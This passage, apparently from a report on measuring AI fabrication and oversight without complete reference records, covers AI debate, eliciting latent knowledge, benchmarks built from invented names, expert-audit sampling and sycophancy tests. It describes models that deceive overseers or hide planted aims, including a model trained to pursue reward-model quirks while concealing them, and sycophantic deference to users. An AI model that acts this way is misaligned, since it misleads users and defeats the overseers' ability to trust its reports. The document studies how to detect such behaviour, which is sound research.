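3. The judge settles one or more of the smaller claims by consulting a record or by working out the answer.
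4. If the judge can do neither, the verdict depends on which side sounds more plausible.

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the arguments rested on verified quotations, and in the programming tests they could rest on a calculation that the judge was able to do. A dispute over the schoolmaster's name can be settled only by the parish register, because the name can't be worked out from anything else. If nobody can consult the register, two models can argue indefinitely for two equally ordinary names.

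Debate can greatly reduce how much of a record the judge has to consult. The judge may need only one line of the register instead of the whole book, but someone still has to be able to read that line.

Plausibility helps people judge to some extent, since those in Carro and colleagues' study ended up somewhat above chance. Part of that result may be due to the debaters, because developers train today's models to be truthful, which may make them less convincing when they argue for a falsehood. Training that rewards models for winning could remove the truthful side's advantage.

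One reply to this argument is that a judge can test a story for internal consistency without any outside record. A lawyer does this when cross-examining a witness. It sometimes works on models too. Recchia and colleagues studied 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model's initial answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, people had caught the model in contradictions, or pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways. (In another 20, the model had simply given the right answer this time.)

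But a contradiction shows only that at least one of two statements is false, and finding none shows even less, because a false story can be consistent. Recchia and colleagues expect the tactic to fail against a model that deceives competently or whose mistaken beliefs fit together. Many fabrications are already consistent when repeated, since Huang and colleagues found that about two thirds of near-certain errors recurred when they asked again.

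Consistency checks also work better on some subjects than others. A false claim in physics conflicts with many other things that the judge may know or can derive, while a false surname for a schoolmaster conflicts with almost nothing. The checks are therefore weakest for the arbitrary facts that models are most likely to invent.

### Long arguments with a flaw nobody can find

An argument may have too many steps for a judge to check them all, even if the judge could check any one of them. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is false. If the opponent can identify which half contains the false step, then repeat this with each remaining half, ten rounds will narrow the dispute to a single step, and the judge has to check only that one. The original debate proposal relies on this kind of narrowing.

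Debate fails if the opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell where the argument goes wrong. If only one of the argument's 1,024 steps is flawed, an opponent who picks a step at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. Every step the judge examines is likely to look fine, so the false argument will probably win. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, after experiments with human debaters.

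The judge could distrust all long arguments, but would then also reject true claims that need them. If each of 100 steps is independently 99 percent likely to be right, there is only a 37 percent chance that all of them are. An honest debater with a complicated case would look no more trustworthy than a dishonest one.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, a variant in which the opponent assigns probabilities to the steps of an argument and doesn't have to find the false one. Their proof that honesty can win depends on assumptions about the argument, including that small changes in those probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Elasky and colleagues' tests don't show whether such arguments are a practical problem, because their debates were short and concerned a single solution.

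### Eliciting latent knowledge

Each of these experiments needed an answer key, hidden from the judge, so that the researchers could count correct verdicts. Success has therefore been measured only where a record exists. A hidden key is a reasonable stand-in for a missing one if the judge behaves the same way in both situations. But researchers tend to choose questions with clear, agreed answers, which may be easier to argue about truthfully than unsettled questions.

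A developer who trains on unsettled questions can also mistake rising reward for progress, because there is no answer key to show that accuracy is falling. Kenton and colleagues could see this happen only because they had the key for their mathematics problems. They consider the most critical open question to be whether their results transfer to subjects without checkable answers, where they expect judges to find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

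The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, called the underlying difficulty "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. This means getting a model to report the information it has when the overseer can't check the report.

The standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The overseer sees only camera footage. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, so the footage looks normal. The system may have predicted the theft, and if so, its internal activity contains that information. The overseer wants to train a second program, the reporter, to read that activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

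People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, two quite different reporters would do equally well:

| | Reports what the system knows | Reports what a person would conclude from the footage |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, footage normal | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| Theft visible in the footage | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Theft hidden by a picture | "Gone" | "Still there" |

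Only the third row separates the reporters, so adding more examples like the first two doesn't help. The overseer can't label the third row correctly, and if they label examples of that kind by watching the footage, the labels will favour the wrong reporter. Cheang and colleagues' classifiers, which detect errors from a model's internal activity, have a similar problem because they also learn from answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

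Researchers can create examples of the third kind by staging thefts and keeping a record of them. A reporter that passes such tests deserves more trust, but it may have learned to recognise only the tricks the researchers thought of.

Solving this problem would help an overseer detect deception, and also fabrication when a model's internal activity shows that it is guessing. It wouldn't supply facts the model never learned. If the schoolmaster's name is only in the unscanned register, an honest reporter could say at most that the model doesn't know it.

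## How to build tests for subjects without a reference record

A test of factual answers can use questions that an ordinary overseer couldn't settle, as long as the evaluator who builds the test knows the truth. Researchers who stage a diamond theft are in the same position, because they know the diamond is gone even when the camera footage looks normal. There are several ways to set up such a test, and they don't all test the same ability.

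### Things that do not exist

The easiest answer key to build is a list of things the evaluator has made up. If nobody has ever held a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human, any description of it is a fabrication, so the evaluator doesn't need to research the right answer.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, produced 62,411 such items from real names in medicine, science, law, public events and culture. Their procedure has five steps:

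1. To make a technical term, a program replaces half the words of a real one, often with a blend of other words. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule", which turns nuclear chemistry into entermolecule chemistry.
2. To name an event, work or place, the program joins a common pattern, such as "Methods in", to a rarer phrase from the same category, such as "Intelligent Human".
3. It looks for each name in Dolma, an open collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text, and discards any name that appears there.
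4. The researchers ask models whether the thing exists, what it means, or when or where it arose.
5. A judge model decides whether each response abstains. Every other response counts as a hallucination, so the denominator is all responses.

Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters took the full test. On average, they hallucinated in 16.2 percent of responses to questions about whether the thing existed and in 33.4 percent of responses to questions about what it meant. Questions about dates and places fell in between, at about 22 and 29 percent. A question about meaning presupposes that there is something to explain, and the models often answered as if there were. Gemma 3 hallucinated much more often than the others, and without it the rates for existence and meaning drop to about 10 and 23 percent.

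Wording didn't affect every model the same way. On a smaller set, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 2.8 percent of the invented terms when asked whether they existed, but explained 35.0 percent of them when asked what they meant. For invented events, works and places, the two rates were almost equal, at 29.3 and 28.6 percent. Specialist training didn't guarantee caution either. SaulLM, a legal model, gave hallucinated answers about 89.7 percent of invented legal terms, compared with 63.8 percent for a general model of the same size.

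An invented name's absence from Dolma doesn't prove that nothing by that name exists, since a real person such as the village schoolmaster of 1890 would pass the same filter. Random recombination makes most accidental matches with real things unlikely, but one item, "Dock Hill miners' strike", sounds like something that could have happened. Other items have meanings that anyone could work out. "Levamisole dermatitis" reads as a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole, and a model that explains it that way without enough caveats may be marked down for a reasonable inference. This could account for part of the gap between the results for the existence and meaning questions.

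An abstention can also contain a fabrication. Of the 64 abstentions Jung and Gonen read, 11 included false information about something related. One model declined to confirm a "Delta Air train crash" and then described a different incident in detail.

### Whether invented items can replace rare ones

Jung and Gonen argue that tests can use invented items in place of real but obscure facts, which take a lot of work to check. They compared invented items with rare real ones, which had at most 15 matches in the Dolma corpus, and common ones, which had at least 500. Across 64 settings (eight models, four kinds of question and two sets of items), abstention rates on invented items had a correlation of 0.755 with those on rare items and 0.322 with those on common items.

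Fan and colleagues, however, found that models abstained on invented artworks and papers but fabricated answers about little-known real ones. Both results can be true, because a correlation doesn't depend on the level of either rate. Suppose four models behave like this:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains on invented items | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Abstains on rare real items | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

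The correlation is 1, yet every model abstains 30 percentage points less often on the rare items than on the invented ones. A correlation measures each figure from the average of its own row, so a constant gap between the rows doesn't affect it. An evaluator who tested only invented items would rank the four models correctly but greatly overestimate how often each one abstains on rare items.

Jung and Gonen's comparison also covers only abstention. A model that answers a question about an invented item is certainly fabricating, but its answer about a rare real item may be right. Two models with the same abstention rate on rare items could therefore have very different error rates.

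The difference in level fits the earlier account of half-familiar names. Ferrando and colleagues tested that mechanism directly in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). By changing the internal signals that mark a name as known or unknown, they could make a model invent details about an unknown name when it would otherwise have declined to answer.

Invented items are good for ranking models and for tracking one model over time with little effort. To estimate how often a model fabricates about real subjects, a test set also needs rare real items with verified answers. It should include well-known items too, because some models that rarely treated invented names as real also abstained more often on common ones. All three kinds of item should use the same question templates, so that differences in wording aren't mistaken for differences in knowledge.

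### Asking the person concerned

Some facts are in no database, but a person who knows them can mark a model's answers. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 33 models to write his biography and marked the results. He is a software researcher who is not widely known and has no known namesakes. Thirteen models made no factual errors. Grok 4 made nine, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open OpenAI model, made at least ten.

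Many of the errors concerned degrees, supervisors and awards, which a determined outsider could have checked. But Grok 4 also wrote that Monperrus was interested in photography, and only he or somebody who knows him well could say that this was wrong.

An error count alone can be misleading, because a model can avoid errors by writing very little. GPT-5-nano wrote the shortest biography and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest, which was about eight times as long. A fairer test would also count correct facts, or ask every model the same list of specific questions.

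The method is easy to try with one person, but we can't tell from one person and one prompt how models treat obscure people in general. A larger test would need volunteers from different countries and occupations who agree to have models write about them. People misremember dates, and some prefer a flattering version of their careers, so a second source is useful where one exists.

Monperrus tried to save labour by giving judge models a list of the false statements he had found. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, found 87.5 percent of the known errors, and almost all of its flags were correct. GPT-4o-mini found 34 percent, and about three quarters of its flags were wrong. Even a perfect judge of this kind would miss any falsehood that wasn't on the list, so the subject has to read the output of each new model.

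### Keeping the record back

An evaluator can also obtain a record that others can't see. For local history, this might mean transcribing a parish register and writing questions about it. A laboratory could use its unpublished results, and a company could use its own archive.

What a test measures depends on who can't see the record. If the model has never had access to the register, it can name the schoolmaster only by luck and should abstain, so the test measures fabrication under complete ignorance. If the model may know the answer and only the grader lacks the key, the test measures detection. Khan and colleagues' debates were the second kind, since the debaters had the story and the judges didn't.

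In a detection test, the grader judges every answer without seeing the key. The evaluator locks the verdicts, then compares them with the key to count the grader's false passes and false fails. The main requirement is expert time, either to find the record or to write a key better than anything public. Expert keys can also be wrong, as some in TheoPhysEval were.

Keeping the answer key secret also works only for a time. Once the evaluator publishes the key, it can enter the training data of later models. Even an unpublished question may reach the developer when the evaluator sends it to a commercial model.

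### Waiting for the answer

Sometimes nobody has the record yet. An evaluator can ask for the probability that a candidate will win next month's by-election, store the reply and score it after the count. A common measure is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the candidate wins and 0.64 if the candidate loses. If such candidates really win 80 percent of the time, the average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25.

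Forecasts are very hard to cheat on because nobody can look up the answer in advance. They test whether a model's stated confidence is reliable, but they give little evidence of whether it makes up facts about the past, since a wrong forecast isn't a fabrication.

Tests that use closed records come closer to the problem of fabrication. Suppose an archive will open a set of government files next January. The evaluator can ask the model now what a minister said at a particular meeting, and have graders assess the replies before the files open. When the files open, the evaluator can score both the model and the graders. But developers replace their models every few months, so by then the results may describe a system that few people still use.

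### Questions without an answer

In other cases the evaluator knows only that no definite answer is justified. For example, a pet owner might ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Each question has no known answer, rests on a false premise, depends on events after the model's training, is a matter of opinion, omits necessary information or is unclear about what the user wants.

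Kirichenko and colleagues copied answerable mathematics and science problems and deleted the context before the final question from each copy. The design is good because each original serves as a control. A model that declines both versions is merely unhelpful, while one that solves the original and asks for the missing information in the copy has distinguished the answerable problem from the unanswerable one.

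The study tested 20 models, the newest from early 2025. The two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they were built from, although they solved more of the answerable problems. Instructions that encouraged abstention helped both kinds of model. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models' internal states distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but their answers don't reflect this.

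The rates may have changed considerably in newer systems, and the judge that identified abstentions agreed with human labels only 88 percent of the time. The questions are also a limited test, because an overseer who reads carefully can see without a record that the dog's weight is missing. A model might learn to notice such gaps and still invent a schoolmaster, because the question about the schoolmaster is clear. Even within AbstentionBench, models abstained almost perfectly on one dataset and almost never on another.

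### Planting a secret

An evaluator who can train a model can decide what it learns. In an auditing exercise, one team trains a model to hold a secret, a false belief or a hidden aim, so that team has a complete record of what there is to find. Another team tries to discover it without that record.

Anthropic researchers trained a Claude model on invented documents about a study of reward models, the systems that score outputs during training. According to the documents, reward models had odd preferences, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training rewarded the model for satisfying some of these preferences and penalized it for mentioning them. Because the researchers had planted this aim themselves, they could check whether a method for inspecting the model found it. The model also acted on preferences that appeared only in the documents. For example, it added a rhyme about the poem itself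 to about 85 percent of the poems it wrote.

Training a model to conceal a known fact is the most direct way to test whether an overseer can detect deception, since the evaluator knows both the truth and what the model learned. It requires training the model, which outside evaluators can rarely do with commercial systems. The evaluator also has to confirm that the training worked, because a model can't conceal a fact it never learned. Even then, a method that finds a planted secret may miss one that arises by accident in ordinary training.

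### Sorting items by coverage

Once the evaluator has questions and answers, the next job is to estimate how often a model has met each fact. Without access to the training data, every measure is a substitute:

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | Public interest in a subject | A famous subject can have obscure details |
| Matches in an open text collection | How often a name or fact appears in writing | Commercial models train on other text, and common names match the wrong person |
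| Citations of a paper | Attention from other researchers | Few of the citing papers may repeat its detailed findings |
| Language of the sources | Whether most of the evidence is in a language with less training text | Translations may have spread the fact more widely |
| Date of the fact | Whether it is newer than the training data | A model with web search can still find it |

Combining measures helps only to a point. Robertson and colleagues used seven statistics, including page views, the length of the Wikipedia article and the number of links to other subjects. They also accounted for the type of fact, since an album's artist is usually better known than its record label. Their difficulty estimates still had a correlation of only −0.40 with the models' scores. Their source, Wikidata, also has thin coverage of subjects outside the English-speaking world, so a well-known Indonesian singer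 might look obscure.

It is usually better to count the documents that mention a fact than those that mention only its subject. For the question of when the mill burned down, that means counting documents that contain both the mill and the year. The count can be more exact for a few open models, because their developers publish the training text. OLMo-7B, for example, was trained on the same version of Dolma that Jung and Gonen searched.

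The evaluator should then draw equal numbers of subjects from each level of coverage. Bang and colleagues, for example, took 500 Wikipedia pages from each of ten levels of centrality. A simple random sample might have included too few pages at one end to support any conclusions about them. They also generated new questions for each run to keep the test out of training data, and results varied little across three runs.

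### Separating the model's gaps from the overseer's

Model coverage and record coverage usually rise and fall together, so when a chatbot does badly on obscure facts, an evaluator can't tell whether a gap in the model or a gap in the record was responsible. A test can separate the two by varying one kind of coverage while holding the other fixed.

Record coverage is the easier one to change. The evaluator collects one set of answers and gives it to two groups of graders, one with the full key and one with half of it. Both groups grade the same answers, so any difference in what they catch comes from the missing entries. The evaluator has to pick the half at random, because entries missing for natural reasons probably belong to harder questions.

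To vary only the model's coverage, the evaluator keeps the answer key complete and compares facts that appear in many documents with facts that appear in few. Recent events are useful because an overseer can look up last week's by-election result, but a model without search can't have learned it. Natural comparisons never isolate coverage completely, because obscure people differ from famous ones in other ways.

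An evaluator can create a complete answer key by planting facts about invented people in a model's training data. For example, the evaluator could invent 300 people and randomly assign 100 to appear in one document each, 100 in ten and 100 in a hundred. Tong and colleagues used a similar method to study confusion between pairs of people. The evaluator could then hide a random half of the key from the graders, which gives six combinations of how often a person appears in training and whether the graders have the answers about that person. If the evaluator also uses the graders' verdicts for further training, the test can show whether false claims become more common about the people whose answers were hidden.

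### A specimen test plan

Suppose a county library wants to know whether it can recommend a chatbot for questions about local history. Each document count below is the number of documents in an open text collection that contain both the subject and the answer. The limits of 15 and 500 come from Jung and Gonen, who applied them only to names.

| Stratum | Items | Source of the answer | Desired response |
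|---|---|---|---|
| Well known (500 documents or more) | 200 | Published histories | The right answer |
| Moderately documented (16 to 499) | 200 | Published histories and newspapers | The right answer |
| Rare (1 to 15) | 200 | Local newspapers and newsletters, checked by two people | The right answer, or abstention |
| Withheld (none) | 200 | Unscanned registers that the library transcribes | Abstention |
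| Invented (none) | 200 | Recombined local names, checked by a local historian | Abstention, or saying that there seems to be no such thing |
| Unanswerable | 200 | Copies of well-known questions with a necessary detail removed | A request for the missing detail |

The test includes a moderately documented stratum because models may guess most about half-familiar names. The withheld stratum contains questions about missing facts for real villages, some of which the model will recognise. With 200 items per stratum, the margin of error for each is at most about 7 percentage points. At five minutes per answer, roughly the pace of Fan and colleagues' annotators, each of the two checkers needs about 17 hours for the rare stratum.

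The library should use the same mix of question templates for real and invented items, start a new conversation for each question, and keep web search either on or off throughout. For each stratum, it should report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, as shares of all 200 questions. An abstention that includes a specific false claim counts as wrong.

Invented results for two chatbots show why the well-known items are necessary:

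| Right / wrong / abstained | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 20 / 0 / 180 | 184 / 8 / 8 |
| Rare | 0 / 4 / 196 | 40 / 60 / 100 |
| Invented | 0 / 2 / 198 | 0 / 40 / 160 |

A does far better than B on invented items, fabricating answers to 1 percent of them against B's 20 percent. But A also declines 90 percent of the questions whose answers are in any local guidebook, so hardly anyone would use it. B is useful for well-known subjects but risky for rare ones, where 60 of its 100 definite answers are wrong. Testing B only on invented items would have understated its error rate on rare subjects, which is 30 percent rather than 20 percent.

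The library can use the same answers to test its own oversight. A librarian or a judge model marks them without seeing the key, and the library then compares the marks with the key. If the marker catches only 24 of B's 60 errors on rare items, the other 36, or 60 percent, would have gone unnoticed in ordinary use.

The invented items are easy to replace for each new round of testing, but the register entries are not, so the library should use half of the entries in the first round and save the rest for later models.

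## How to estimate failure rates from partial records and expert audits

When a model is in ordinary use, nobody knows the correct answers in advance, as an evaluator does in a planned test. If a county library's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month, the library may be able to pay experts to check only a few hundred answers. The failure rate it reports will depend heavily on which answers they check.

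### Verification bias

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. A blood test for a protein called PSA can suggest prostate cancer, but doctors need a biopsy to confirm it. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes the usual practice of recommending a biopsy only if the PSA level is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. Doctors therefore learn little about how many men below the threshold have cancer. Verification bias is the error that results when checked cases differ systematically from unchecked ones. Begg and Greenes described it in 1983 and proposed a correction.

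The same bias arises when a company sends its experts only the answers that a judge model has flagged. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Checked by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 100 | 40 | All 140 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 760 | None |

Among the checked answers, the judge seems to have caught every error, because the experts never see the 100 it missed. It also seems to flag every right answer, although it flags only 40 of 800. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same effect in medicine, where checking only positive results makes a test look better than it is at finding disease and worse than it is at clearing healthy people.

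Begg and Greenes's method uses the checked cases to estimate how many unchecked cases with the same test result have the disease. To apply it to the judge, the company therefore needs experts to check some of the unflagged answers. If they check a random 86 of the 860 unflagged answers and find ten errors, the company can estimate that all 860 contain about 100 errors and that the judge catches about half of all errors.

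This estimate becomes unreliable when the judge misses few errors. If only 10 of the 860 answers were wrong, a random sample of 86 would include none of them about a third of the time, and the judge would again look perfect. The simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found that existing corrections don't solve this problem.

Researchers can easily overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 medical investigations from 1976 to 1980, which found the bias, unrecognised, in 26 percent of them.

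Gaps in a reference record cause the same bias, because overseers tend to check whatever they can look up. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, 4 percent of the 8,000 covered answers and 30 percent of the 2,000 uncovered ones were wrong, so checking only the covered answers gave an error rate of 4 percent when the true rate was 9.2 percent. No statistical correction can fix this without checks of some uncovered answers.

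### Where to spend 300 expert checks

Suppose the overseer can afford 300 expert checks. If *n* random checks find a failure rate *p*, the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary between samples, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The true rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

A random sample of 300 of the 10,000 answers would include about 60 uncovered ones. The standard error of their 30 percent failure rate is √(0.3 × 0.7/60), or 5.9 percentage points, so the overseer would know only that the rate is probably between 18 and 42 percent. Using all 300 checks on uncovered answers cuts the standard error to 2.6 points and narrows the range to between 25 and 35 percent.

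The overall rate is again *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*, where *c* is the share of answers that the record covers, but *a* and *b* are now estimates of the failure rates in the covered and uncovered groups. Its standard error is

√(*c*²*s*ₐ² + (1 − *c*)²*s*ᵦ²)

where *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ are the standard errors for the two groups. In the example, *s*ₐ is zero because the record settles every covered answer, so the standard error of the overall rate is 0.2 × 2.6, or about 0.5 points. A random 300 from all the answers, used without the record, would give 1.7 points.

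This assumes the record is right. The overseer could test that assumption by using 50 of the checks on covered answers, which would raise the standard error for the uncovered group only from 2.6 to 2.9 points.

Even if those 50 checks find no mistakes, the record may still contain many. The chance that *n* random checks all miss a problem with frequency *f* is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *f* is about 3/*n*. By this "rule of three", the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n* after *n* checks with no failures. For 50 checks, that is 6 percent, or 480 of the record's 8,000 verdicts, more than the 320 errors the record lists.

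By the same rule, a random sample with no failures can still leave a small group's failure rate uncertain. If 300 answers checked at random had no failures, the overall failure rate would probably be below 1 percent. But only about 60 of those answers would be in the uncovered group, where the rate could still be 5 percent.

Experts can't settle every answer either. Suppose they check 300 answers that the record doesn't cover, give up on 60, and find 72 errors in the other 240. Leaving out the 60 gives an error rate of 30 percent, which assumes that the answers too hard to check are wrong as often as the rest. Without that assumption, the report should give the whole range of possible rates for the sample, from 24 percent if all 60 are right to 44 percent if all 60 are wrong.

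### Combining expert checks with automatic grades

An overseer who also has a judge model can get cheap grades for every answer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the tradeoff: a small set of human labels gives a noisy estimate, while a large set of judge verdicts gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. In its simplest form,

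estimated failure rate = judge's rate on all answers + (experts' rate − judge's rate, on the answers that both graded)

The judge in the earlier example of an obscure subject passed 60 percent of wrong answers and failed 5 percent of right ones. If 30 percent of the 2,000 answers that the record doesn't cover are wrong, the judge would fail 15.5 percent of the 2,000. Suppose the experts and the judge both grade a random 300 of these answers, and the experts fail 90 while the judge fails 47. The experts' failure rate is 14.3 percentage points higher, so the combined estimate is 15.5 + 14.3, or 29.8 percent.

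The correction removes the judge's bias, but this judge is too inaccurate to save much work. The standard error falls only from 2.6 to about 2.5 points. A judge that passed 10 percent of wrong answers and failed 5 percent of right ones would reduce it to about 1.5 points. Reaching that precision without a judge would take about 970 expert checks. A later version of the method, PPI++, adjusts the weight of the judge's grades, so a poor judge does less harm. But judges are usually worst on questions where they have no reference answer, which are also the questions that most need experts, so the method probably saves the least work there.

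The experts must also check a representative sample of the answers whose failure rate the overseer wants to estimate. If they checked only covered answers and happened to find the same failure rate there as the judge did, the correction would be zero. The overseer would then report a failure rate of 15.5 percent for the uncovered answers, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

Experts can check some kinds of answer more often than others, as long as every answer has a known chance of selection and the estimate accounts for that chance. Estimation is harder when experts use earlier results to choose what to check next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of the method to AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, although newer versions relax this assumption.

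### Random tax audits

Tax authorities have long estimated failures that they mostly can't see. Employers report most people's wages to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), but often nobody reports what a self-employed plumber earned. The agency's ordinary audits target risky returns and so find more misreporting than is typical, as the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) acknowledges. For its estimates of individual income tax, the agency therefore audits a stratified random sample, with returns drawn at random within separate groups of taxpayers.

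For the 2014 to 2016 tax years, the IRS estimated that people misreported 1 percent of income when a third party reported it and withheld tax. The figure was 6 percent when a third party reported it but withheld no tax, and 55 percent when there was little or no third-party reporting.

Even random audits miss a great deal. To correct for this, the IRS compares examiners with one another and estimates what the best of them would have found on every return. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's auditor, this adjustment raises the estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. For sole proprietors, whose income the agency mostly can't see, the estimate rises from $34 billion to $80 billion. The adjustment can't capture what every examiner misses, and it can overstate the loss if examiners wrongly identify misreporting.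 The 55 percent figure therefore depends partly on a statistical model.

The figures are also old. According to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, the latest projection is that people and businesses did not pay $696 billion of their 2022 taxes on time and will never pay $606 billion of that. The projection largely assumes that compliance hadn't changed since the earlier audits. An update was due in autumn 2025, but EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026) reports that the IRS had still not published it by mid-November 2026.

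A Danish experiment found a similar contrast. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately left the rest unaudited. An earlier version of the paper put evasion at 0.3 percent of third-party-reported income and 37 percent of self-reported income.

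Third parties reported 95 percent of all income. Weighting the two rates by these shares gives an overall evasion rate of about 2 percent, but nearly nine tenths of the evasion was in the 5 percent of income that no third party reported.

The experiment randomised audits but not third-party reporting, so differences between wages and business income could explain part of the contrast. The evidence that detection affects behaviour comes from the next year, when the tax authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers. Kleven and colleagues found that both the letters and the earlier audits raised self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties.

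### From taxpayers to AI systems

The sampling methods apply directly to AI. An overseer can group answers by how well the reference record covers them, check a random sample from each group, and allow for errors the checkers miss.

The size of the difference doesn't carry over to chatbots. Taxpayers usually know which income the authority can see, and they save money by hiding the rest. Chatbots often don't know what their overseer can check, so a similar pattern would have to come from ignorance of the subject or from training. Taxpayers also make honest mistakes, and GAO reports that the IRS can't clearly separate these from deliberate evasion. An audit of chatbot answers likewise can measure the failure rate, but not how much of it is deception.

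AI overseers can check the same answer twice, an advantage over the IRS, which can't test its adjustment by auditing the same taxpayer again. Suppose two experts independently check the same set of answers. The first finds 60 errors and the second finds 50, including 40 that the first also found. The first expert caught 40 of the second's 50, or 80 percent, so the 60 errors the first found are probably about 80 percent of the total, which makes 75. Together the two found 70, so about five remain. This estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for both experts to spot, and the IRS's method has the same weakness.

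Old audits are probably even less useful for AI than for tax. An IRS estimate based on eight-year-old audits may still be roughly right if taxpayers' habits change slowly, but a chatbot's failure rate can change as soon as the developer replaces the model.

### Consistency across related questions

Some checks need neither experts nor an answer key. The simplest is to ask a model related questions and see whether the answers can all be true. If its answers are that a schoolmaster was born in 1850 and took up his post in 1880 at the age of 35, at least one of the three details is false. Probabilities can also conflict. If a model assigns a 70 percent chance that a mill burned down before 1890 and a 50 percent chance that it burned down in 1890 or later, the two add up to 120 percent, when they can total at most 100.

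Counting contradictions gives a minimum failure rate. If an overseer asks 250 separate pairs of related questions and 30 pairs of answers contradict each other, at least 30 of the 500 answers, or 6 percent, are wrong. The true rate could be far higher. If the model had given the schoolmaster's age in 1880 as 30, all its answers would have been consistent, even if his entire career was made up.

### BASIL and rational updating

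Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, apply a consistency check to sycophancy. Their test doesn't need a correct answer, so it can cover moral questions as well as factual ones. It has four steps:

1. The researchers ask the model how likely an outcome is, such as a negotiation ending in a deal.
2. They ask how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were going to happen, and how likely if it weren't.
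3. They use Bayes' rule to calculate what the model should believe after seeing the evidence, given its own earlier answers.
4. They ask what it does believe after seeing the evidence, first with no opinion in the question, then with a named third party predicting the outcome, and finally with the user predicting it.

Suppose the model initially gives a deal a 50 percent chance. It says that a friendly opening message is 60 percent likely if there will be a deal and 30 percent likely if there won't. After a friendly message, its probability should be

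(0.6 × 0.5)/(0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 67 percent

If a model puts the chance of a deal at 67 percent when the prompt gives no opinion, 70 percent when "Emma" expects a deal and 85 percent when the user does, the 15-point difference between the last two answers is the sign of sycophancy. Comparing the user with Emma accounts for the possibility that anyone's opinion is evidence. The control is imperfect because a user asking about their own negotiation may know more than a stranger.

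Atwell and colleagues found a significant extra shift towards the user's opinion in every model for which they report this measure. When they asked for each probability once, the shift was equivalent to moving from 50 to about 52 percent in Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 50 to about 76 percent in Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model. Adding a third party's opinion moved GPT-4o-mini much more than replacing the third party with the user did.

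When a model had reacted too little to the evidence, deferring to the user's opinion often moved it closer to the correct update by accident. An overseer who measured only the distance from Bayes' rule could therefore mistake sycophancy for better reasoning.

The researchers also trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers. In the same version of the test, the extra effect of the user's opinion fell by about 90 percent, but the effect of a third party's opinion rose from almost nothing to more than half the original user effect. The training seems to have made the model respond more similarly to the two sources without making it ignore unsupported opinions.

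BASIL measures how a model's beliefs change, regardless of whether they are correct. A model that is 90 percent sure the mill burned down in 1887 can update perfectly on all new evidence and get an excellent score, even if the fire was in 1891.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction compares answers from several models instead of several answers from one. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, reward an answer if it helps to predict what other models will say. A separate model, the predictor, estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without help and then after seeing another model's answer. The model that supplied the help scores

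log *P*(other answer, given this answer) − log *P*(other answer)

If the help raises the probability from 20 to 60 percent, the score is log 3, or about 1.1 in natural logarithms. An answer that changes nothing scores zero, and one that makes the prediction worse loses points. The idea is that an informed answer helps to predict others, including their mistakes, because someone who can solve a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

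Qiu and colleagues rely on a theorem that honest answering is an equilibrium if all the models start with the same expectations. That means no model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. They also prove an approximate version for large groups of models with different expectations.

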